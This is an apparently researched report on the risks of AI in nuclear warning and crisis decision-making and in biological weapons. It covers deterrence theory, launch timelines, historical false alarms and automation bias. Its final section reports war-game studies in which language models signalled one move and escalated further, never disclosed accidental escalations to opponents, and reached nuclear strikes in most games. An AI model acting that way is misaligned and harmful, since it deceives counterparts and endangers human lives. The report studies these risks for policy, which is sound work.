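# Artificial intelligence in nuclear and biological warfare: the dangers, and what a state would need to regulate and encourage

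## Nuclear deterrence, the ban on biological weapons, and the AI involved

Nuclear-armed states use software to spot missile launches, sort intelligence and plan operations, and some of that software now uses artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. In biology, AI models help researchers search the literature and design proteins or genomes, and they could help people developing weapons in the same ways. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and most of them openly base their defence policy on having them. But nearly every state has renounced biological weapons by treaty, so anyone who builds them today almost certainly does so in secret.

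### Deterrence and the second strike

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, define nuclear deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face unacceptable consequences in retaliation. The strength of this threat depends on the victim's ability to carry it out after a first strike. The weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate make up a state's second-strike force. The United States divides its nuclear weapons among missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Silos are in fixed locations, while submarines are hard to find, so the second-strike force relies mostly on submarines. An attack aimed at the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system is called counterforce, and the better one side gets at it, the less the other can count on its second strike.

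That worry underlies the idea of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for more weapons in peacetime (arms-race stability). Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the theory of crisis stability to Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling saw that in a crisis the fear of being attacked can push a leader to attack, because a first strike destroys weapons that the other side would otherwise fire. Each side becomes more afraid because it knows the other is making the same calculation.

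A little arithmetic makes the mechanism clearer. Let *p* be the probability, in a leader's mind, that the enemy is about to strike. Let *A* be the damage from being struck first, and *B* the damage that the enemy's surviving weapons would do if the leader struck first instead. Suppose that waiting costs nothing when the enemy was never going to attack. Then striking first looks better only if

*p* × *A* > *B*, or in other words *p* > *B*/*A*.

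Against an enemy with a secure second-strike force, *B* is nearly as large as *A*, so the leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before pre-empting made sense. If counterforce could cut *B* to a fifth of *A*, a one-in-five suspicion would be enough. This simple model leaves out politics, conscience and limited strikes, but it shows two ways AI could do damage. AI can raise *p* by giving bad warnings or bad advice, and it can lower *B* by improving the tracking of submarines and mobile missiles.

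Acton thinks arms-race stability depends on the same fear, but over years instead of minutes. A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack may put them on alert, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister feared a Soviet nuclear strike. Given months, it may move weapons it already has. Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis, and Acton thinks this contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba. Given years, the state builds more weapons, and its rivals may see the build-up as a threat.

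Critics of this analysis usually object that countries go to war over politics, not over the hardness of silos. Acton agrees that politics causes wars, but argues that once a dispute has become dangerous, for whatever reason, neither side should feel pressed to fire out of fear that the other will fire first. He also thinks that a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike, and the arithmetic above does not cover that limited use.

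Governments use the term "strategic stability" loosely. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 that it meant the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike. Acton writes that Russian officials have since extended it to conventional forces, and that many Chinese writers on the subject doubt that it fits a relationship between unequal powers. Two delegations can therefore both endorse strategic stability and want different things from an agreement about AI.

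### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that detect an attack, inform the leader and carry out an order. States organise it differently, and this section uses the American system as its example because it is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it is made up of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy call the standard these systems must all meet "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order and must never launch or detonate a weapon without one. These requirements conflict, because most safeguards against a mistaken launch also make an intended launch harder.

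*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lays out the sequence for a Russian missile attack minute by minute. The timeline is an outside expert's reconstruction, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Infrared satellites see the hot exhaust of the rising missiles and send the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Assessment | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
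| 4–10 | Conference | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president, advisers dial in, and the head of Strategic Command briefs the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Second assessment | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | Decision | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | Order | The president picks an option and proves his identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the launch order |
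| 20–27 | Execution | Crews check the order and the silo-based missiles leave |
| 27–30 | Impact | The first Russian warheads land |

Strategic Command, which appears in the table, is the military command responsible for US nuclear forces. The assessment step relies on what American officials call dual phenomenology, the rule that a warning should draw on two independent sources that use different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. The rule is meant to keep a fault in either source from causing a false alarm. But on Blair's timeline, the president hears of the attack before the radars have detected it. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, notes that a president under this pressure might decide to launch before the ground systems can provide any data.

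The conference comes in two forms. In an emergency conference, officers and advisers work out what is happening. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal decision conference to select and authenticate an order, which the president can give without anyone's consent. Most of the options come from a book of prepared strikes that a military aide carries close to the president. Planners can draw up a new strike during a crisis, but only a small one if time is short.

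Crews can carry out a launch order quickly. The order is about 150 characters long, according to Knight-Boyle. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 silo-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch them. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

Blair's timeline gives the president about seven minutes to decide whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service's overview of launch authority reports estimates of less than ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives "at best 2-3 minutes". The estimates differ mainly in how much of the missiles' half-hour flight they allow for confirming that the attack is real. The time needed to get American missiles away after a decision looks less uncertain. In Blair's timeline, the last silo missile leaves ten minutes after the president's choice, and a 1975 RAND study published by the National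 Security Archive (2019) put American missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after a decision.

Missiles fired from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the time, according to the Congressional Research Service. On Blair's figures, the order to launch would have to come by about minute five of a 15-minute attack for every silo missile to get out in time. Officers may still be trying to reach the president at that point, so the option of launching before the attack lands barely exists.

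All of these numbers apply only if the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, a posture known as launch under attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president could instead wait, because submarines at sea could retaliate hours later. There is also no such deadline when the president is the one who raises nuclear use, for instance by considering first use in a conventional war that is going badly. Claims that AI will give a leader more time, or that rival AI will leave less, are mostly about launch under attack.

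### What the biological ban covers

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. An older agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had banned only the use of such weapons. The BWC goes after the weapons themselves. Under its first article, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep two things:

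- microbes, other biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes;
- weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

The first item bans agents by purpose and quantity rather than by name. A laboratory may grow a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine, and a defence ministry may study how one spreads in order to build detectors. The same culture would break the treaty if the state meant to put it in a weapon. People in the field call such work dual-use research because its methods or results can be used for both protection and harm. The wording has aged well in one respect, since it covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production" and so needs no amendment to include an organism designed with an AI model.

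The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no standing body that inspects laboratories to check whether their work is what their owners say it is. Whether any such body could do this has long been disputed. States can consult one another about problems and take complaints to the UN Security Council.

Several states ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. Japan used plague and other diseases against Chinese civilians before and during the Second World War, and the United States kept an offensive programme until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. The Soviet programme matters most here because it continued after the ban. The Soviet Union helped to write the BWC, signed it in 1972, served as one of its three depositary governments, and then expanded its weapons work. Much of that work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian biotechnology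 enterprise and did some real civilian research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin, when the violation had lasted for about two decades.

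### The kinds of AI

"AI" in this field covers programs with little in common, and arguments go wrong when a fact about one kind gets attached to another.

Classifiers sort data into categories, for example by distinguishing a missile plume from sunlight on cloud, or a mobile launcher from a lorry. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count as AI the older rule-based software that identifies launches from sensor data and passes them to human operators. Such software always produces the same output from the same input, and engineers can trace why. Statements that nuclear forces have used AI "for decades" refer largely to this software. Newer classifiers learn their categories from examples, so they can detect patterns that nobody could write down as rules, but their mistakes are harder to foresee. Mishra and Reiner's most concrete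 example from American warning systems is Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for the command that watches North American airspace. Classifiers also search satellite images for mobile missiles, which is as useful for counterforce (strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces) as for warning.

Language models learn from enormous quantities of text and produce text in reply. A language model becomes the core of an agent when it is given tools, such as search or computer code, and a goal to pursue over many steps. In the nuclear sequence, language models fit most naturally around the conference, where they could summarise intelligence, scan diplomatic messages for signs of escalation and draft options. Software that filters, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides counts as decision support. Mishra and Reiner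 write that nuclear commands could use language processing in these ways and often do, but they name no fielded system. The direction of policy is easier to document. The US nuclear policy review of 2018 did not mention AI directly, but by 2025 Strategic Command was telling Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop".

Language models also matter in biology, as tutors and laboratory assistants. Biological design tools are a separate group of models, trained on biological data to predict or generate proteins, genomes or other structures. Two examples in the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* are AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models genetic sequences on the scale of whole genomes. Defence laboratories can use such tools to look for vaccines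 and treatments, but a weapons programme could use them to look for a more dangerous agent. In both cases the tools produce predictions, which someone with a laboratory, trained staff and materials still has to test. The Belfer Center judges that these physical obstacles still matter but are weakening. How far AI helps a team overcome them is a question of uplift, which means how much more a person or team can achieve with AI than without it.

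### What a state can do about it

From here on, "national programme" means the laws, orders, procurement rules, budgets and review bodies through which a state governs its own military AI. Its four instruments are forbidding a use, controlling access, testing a system and funding an alternative. The United States already has parts of all four, though some are stronger than others.

The American defence act for the 2025 fiscal year includes a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action. This leans towards a prohibition, but it is only a statement of policy, worded with "should". The nearest biological example of control is synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. American rules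 on screening cover federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, according to the Belfer Center. For testing, Congress used the 2022 defence act to order an independent review of nuclear weapons, the warning system, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), to look for cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use. This kind of examination, called a fail-safe review, is most useful when repeated. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years, and contracts on that scale will do much to determine which AI goes into the system, regardless of stated policy.

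Anyone drafting a fuller programme would need answers to these questions:

- Does machine learning make warning of a nuclear attack more trustworthy, and how do language models behave as advisers in a crisis?
- What must a person know, and be able to refuse, before "human control" of a launch means anything?
- Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles well enough to threaten a second-strike force?
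- How much does AI add to a state's biological weapons effort, and why would the resulting instability look different from the nuclear kind?
- What should a state forbid, control, test and fund in each area, and who could check, given that much of the work is secret and rivals may not hold back?

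## AI in the detection of nuclear attack

In the American warning system, infrared satellites detect a missile's heat several minutes before ground radars can check the detection. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, explain that the satellite system compared each heat signature with those from earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar in infrared. A very sensitive system swamps its operators with irrelevant detections, but a less sensitive one may miss a launch. The two senators called this balance "a continuing problem", which advocates of machine learning hope to ease.

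### What computers do now, and what they might do next

Computers have done much of the work of detecting nuclear attack from the start. The first radar of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) began operating at Thule, Greenland, in 1960. According to Ray's official history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the computers displayed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, and an alarm level on screens in Colorado. Ordinarily, operators did not have to do anything to produce this information. Today's software raises an alert when data cross preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, if two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

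Machine learning could be used at several stages of detecting a nuclear attack. A model could search sensor readings for patterns too faint for fixed rules to catch, or search satellite images for launch preparations. It could also classify the objects detected. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile. Data fusion combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single picture, which a language model could then summarise for commanders.

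The most detailed public example of data fusion is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a Pentagon call for proposals that closed in September 2026. The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and displays the result within five seconds of receiving the data, ideally within two. Each output must come with a confidence score and a record of its data sources. The alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", so in some uses no person would need to act on them.

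The Pentagon's call concerns space and missile threats in general. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links it to missile defence, where crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. A false alarm there may waste an expensive interceptor, but that loss is survivable. However, Saltini and colleagues point out that many American systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so software that the Pentagon buys for missile defence could also inform nuclear warning.

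### False alarms from 1960 to 1983

On 5 October 1960, days after the Thule radar began operating, the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that handles missile warning. The radar swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the moon took about 20 minutes to pass from the lower to the upper. Ray writes that NORAD staff treated the alarm as false because no predicted impact points followed it. Engineers then stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. Vehicles near the antennas and test equipment caused the next false alarms, then satellites and orbiting debris caused more, and each source needed a different remedy.

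The moon story has become more dramatic in later retellings. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) writes that the radar reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on their runways. Ray gives no percentage and describes no panic.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow sent its output to the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), which corrects the popular story that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

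Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders took six minutes to dismiss the warning. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that it was very probably false, but their doubts did not reach Brzezinski until he was about to act.

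The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles to other command posts, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater found that staff rejected the data within minutes, for three reasons:

- the sensors themselves showed no missiles;
- the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce;
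- different command posts were seeing different numbers.

Even so, bomber crews started their engines. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers, had told its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack. After the incident, it told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's processed data with data coming straight from the sensors.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when sunlight reflecting off clouds led satellites to report five American missiles. According to an account by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, summarised by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, procedure required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. Petrov reasoned that a first strike would need far more than five missiles, and he did not report the alert as real. Orlando thinks the superiors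 would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had, but this is hard to know, because they might have had doubts too. Petrov's reasoning was a gamble, because a small strike on the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same on his screen.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. A worked example shows how strong this effect is, using illustrative inputs because nobody knows the true chance of an attack and states keep their warning systems' error rates secret.

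Let the chance of a real attack on a given day be *a* = 1 in 100,000. Let a satellite system detect *d* = 99% of real attacks and raise a false alarm on *f* = 0.1% of the other days. The chance that an alarm is real is then

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

In ten million days, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

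| Warning system | Real alarms in ten million days | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Satellites alone, with a tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Satellites and radar, with independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Satellites and radar, with radar repeating half of the satellites' false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

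The third row includes only alarms that both the satellites and the radar raise, on the assumption that radar is as accurate as the satellites. If the sensors are independent, both give a false alarm on 0.1% of 0.1% of days, or one day in a million. An independent check therefore reduces false alarms much more than a tenfold improvement in one sensor.

The last row is the most worrying if AI handles the data. Suppose one model processes both satellite and radar data, and when it mistakes something harmless for an attack in the satellite data, it makes the same mistake in the radar data half the time. The screen would show two confirmations, but together they would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. With these inputs, if radar repeated more than about one in a hundred of the satellites' false alarms, a double alarm would be more likely false than real.

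The historical record was worse than the example in one respect. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 at which duty officers evaluated possible threats to North America, or one every four days or so. Four incidents went further, to a threat assessment conference with more senior people. Four in 18 months is about seven times the daily rate of false alarms in the example, and at that rate only about one such conference in 740 would concern a real attack. (Staff called one of the four partly to make sure everyone knew that there was no threat, so the comparison is rough.)

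Politics affects the calculation through *a*, the chance of attack. If a severe crisis raised it to 1 in 1,000 a day, an alarm from the satellites alone would be about 50% likely to be real, even though the equipment had not changed. Officers can also look at how many missiles the alarm shows and where they are heading, as Petrov did. But a confidence score can mislead them if they read it as the chance of war, because a score of 99.9% may mean only that a signal looks very much like a missile.

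### Where machine learning could help

Reducing false detections is probably the best use of AI here. Besides the conferences on possible threats, American officers held 3,703 routine ones in those 18 months to deal with other detections and changes to the sensors. Software that correctly identified the causes of more of these events would let people give more attention to the few that mattered. Agahi adds that a model could detect unusual sensor readings and alert operators that a warning came from broken equipment.

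Better analysis of sensor data would not have caught every past failure. In June 1980 the sensors were working, but the equipment that passed on their results was faulty. NORAD responded in part by adding ordinary programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched its source data. Simpler software, which engineers can test more thoroughly, may provide some of the protection people now hope to get from AI.

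AI could also reduce missed signals. Saltini and colleagues expect models that combine several sensors to get better at distinguishing warheads from decoys. In the example above, raising detection from 99% to 99.9% would barely change how much an alarm should be trusted, but it would matter to a state that feared a surprise attack. A leader who trusts the system to detect an attack may feel less pressure to act on a vague suspicion.

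Earlier warning has drawbacks as well as benefits. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, notes that AI could identify launch preparations in satellite images. But a state that moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons may be preparing to attack or trying to protect them from attack. Reporting the movement sooner doesn't show which, and it could make a leader more suspicious before anyone has fired.

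Even a perfect missile detector would leave the purpose of a launch uncertain. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that officers called a threat conference because the projected path of one missile took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the missiles, but the officers still needed to know why the Soviets had fired them. Agahi thinks AI systems may lack the political and military context to make that judgement.

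### Scarce data and deliberate deception

There has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real examples of one on which to train a detection model. They do have recordings of test flights, space launches and the many conventional missiles launched in recent wars. A model can learn from these what a missile looks like, but to train it to recognize a nuclear first strike, developers would have to simulate one.

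A simulation contains only what its designers think an enemy would do. A model trained on simulated mass attacks might do well on those and badly on a small or strange one. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether crews who worked from checklists could cope with an attack unlike the scenario they expected. But people can at least stop and reason about an unfamiliar case, whereas a model may misclassify it with high confidence.

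Scarce data also makes a model's error rate hard to establish. As a rule of thumb, if a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, its developers can be 95% confident that the true daily rate is below 3/*n*. To support the improved false-alarm rate in the table, 0.01% a day, they would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. They can replay old recordings to speed this up, but infrared warning satellites have only been in service since about 1970, and early recordings come from different sensors. Nobody can measure the 99% detection rate against real attacks.

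An enemy could also try to deceive a warning system by hiding an attack or faking one. Neither idea is new, and by 1961 the Air Force was already asking for protection against jamming of the BMEWS radars. Saltini argues that AI adds its own weaknesses, because an adversary who can tamper with a model or its data can cause wrong outputs that operators find hard to explain. Fusion gives such an adversary more data sources to corrupt. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, adds that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems creates new cyber vulnerabilities whether or not the new systems use AI.

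Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff who recognised the errors of June 1980 could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come just before it. An enemy who could produce false alarms on demand might need only a few to teach the crews to ignore the warning of a real attack.

### Operators and their displays

Most proposals keep a person in the chain to catch the machine's mistakes. This safeguard is less reliable than it appears because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make one doubt it.

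Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to prompt them about a real event, students missed it 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed the same events 3% of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

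In a warning centre, the first kind of error would mean overlooking an attack that the software had not flagged, and the second would mean accepting a false alarm. The percentages come from students in a laboratory and won't carry over to missile-warning officers, who train for the job and know what is at stake. The conditions may still be similar, because an officer would also be working beside a machine that is nearly always right and would have very little experience of the cases in which it fails.

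People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training could help, but that a short introduction to AI may be worse than none.

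Fusion software, which combines conflicting inputs into one consistent picture, can hide the signs of a false alarm. In June 1980, staff knew something was wrong because the numbers on their displays kept changing and the command posts' data disagreed. Fusion software might have discarded the false numbers, which would have been an improvement. It might instead have fitted them into a plausible track with a high confidence score, removing the inconsistencies that revealed the error.

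The Defense Innovation Unit's requirements for transparent reasoning and a record of sources help only if someone has time to read the record and the displayed reasoning matches what the model did. Saltini writes that no current technique makes a large model interpretable without some loss of performance. A simpler protection, used in 1980, is to show officers direct sensor data next to the processed version. Hart and Goldwater describe command posts that received some satellite and radar data both directly and through NORAD, so staff could compare two separate computations. If a modernised system sent everything through one fusion model, staff could no longer make that comparison, and the warning would move towards the last row of the table.

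### Where the saved time goes

Faster processing by AI could give leaders more time to think, as its supporters often say, but at most about three minutes on Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack. That is the time between the satellites' first detection and the warning teams' assessment, after which officers start calling the president. Radars could not confirm the attack much sooner, because they have to wait for the missiles to come into view. During the extra minutes, the president would therefore have only the satellites' data.

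An attack from a nearby submarine leaves much less time for AI to save. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a rocket body falling from orbit for a missile launched off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

An earlier improvement in warning suggests that leaders won't necessarily use extra time to verify an attack. In the early 1960s, the BMEWS radars gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the infrared satellites that followed raised this to between 25 and 30. By the late 1970s, though, American war plans included launch under attack, and the National Security Archive cites Blair's view that this weakened older safeguards such as confirming that an attack was in progress. The satellites didn't make that policy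 inevitable, but launching before impact would have been much harder without the minutes they added.

There is little sign that faster computers have given presidents more time to decide. In 1979 Brzezinski believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Forty years later, Blair estimated about seven. These are rough figures from different people, so they don't rule out some improvement, and faster missiles may have offset part of any gain. Orlando thinks hypersonic weapons and radar evasion could cut decision time to three minutes.

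Whether a leader gets the time that AI saves depends on how the procedures set the deadline. If the leader must decide by the last moment at which missiles can be launched before the attack hits them, a minute saved in processing gives the leader another minute to think or to wait for radar data. If each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, the briefing, decision and launch order all happen earlier, and the leader has no more time to think.

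## Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

Sensors can detect missiles in flight, but a leader has to judge what the enemy intends and how to respond. A language model could influence both judgements without any authority to launch. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

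In the calculation of whether to strike first, *p* is the probability that a leader assigns to an imminent enemy strike. A model that summarises intelligence can change *p* by what it leaves out. If 200 reports describe troops moving forward and three describe officers going home on leave, the summary may leave out the three. If staff ask a model to predict what the adversary will do, it gives them an estimate of *p* directly. A model that drafts the options affects which ones the leader considers. If a model plays the enemy in exercises, officers may come to expect a real opponent to behave as it does.

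A missile alarm leaves little time for any of this, but a crisis that builds over days leaves much more.

### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes the most detailed public test of how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. In a tournament, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

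On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended move (its signal) and chose its actual move (its action), which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and then saw each other's signals and actions, so a model could build a reputation and exploit it later.

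The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 steps, adapted from one by the American strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each step a value but showed the models only the descriptions. Eight steps had values below zero, running from symbolic restraint down to complete surrender, and zero meant returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure had values from 3 to 100. Nuclear signalling began at 125, a limited tactical strike was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850, and full strategic nuclear war was 1,000.

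A territory score decided the winner, and a lead of five points ended the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Any action at 125 or above carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that moved it up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew that the increase was unintended.

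| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

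(The wins leave out games between copies of the same model.)

At low levels of the escalation ladder, Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time, and its opponents learned to trust its signals. Between levels 200 and 500, it escalated further than it had signalled 70% of the time. It often threatened cities but never started a full strategic war.

GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and it lost. Its median peak escalation level in those games was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, the median peak was 900. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes. An accident turned those strikes into full strategic war, and its only other strategic war also resulted from an accident.

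Gemini was the least predictable model and the only one to choose strategic war deliberately. It did so by the fourth turn of a scenario whose briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike first. Given the same briefing, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the intelligence had significant gaps.

No model chose any of the eight steps below zero, which included proposing a ceasefire. The models did choose to return to pre-crisis positions 45 times, about 7% of all choices, so Payne slightly overstates the case in concluding that they never accommodated an opponent or withdrew. Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions at 125 or above. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

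The game's random draw caused accidental escalations in 18 of the 21 games (86%). The prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly describes these accidents as models choosing to escalate further than their own reasoning supported.

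### What the 95% figure counts

Some news reports say the models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and others say they used them in 95%. Payne's paper contains both figures. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne labels tactical use, in 20 of the 21. In the one game without tactical use, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without either side passing 125.

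King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has signalling in the headline and a quotation from Payne about tactical use further down. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% of games, which is close to the average of the three models' separate rates, 76%. The share of games with tactical use is higher, because a game counts if either player uses tactical nuclear weapons.

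Payne counted every action at 450 or above as nuclear use, but at two of those steps, 850 and 950, a side only threatens or prepares a strategic strike. He mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon, so as many as three of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear strike. The count probably also includes accidents, as the count for strategic war does. Nearly every game therefore reached the level Payne counts as nuclear use, but a model may have decided to fire a nuclear weapon in fewer than 95% of them.

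### Tests before and since

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), which started this line of work, put five off-the-shelf models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to fall into arms races, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. Nuclear use was near-universal in the 2026 game, but the two games had different rules, scenarios and choices, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more prone to use nuclear weapons.

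A much larger test points to lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

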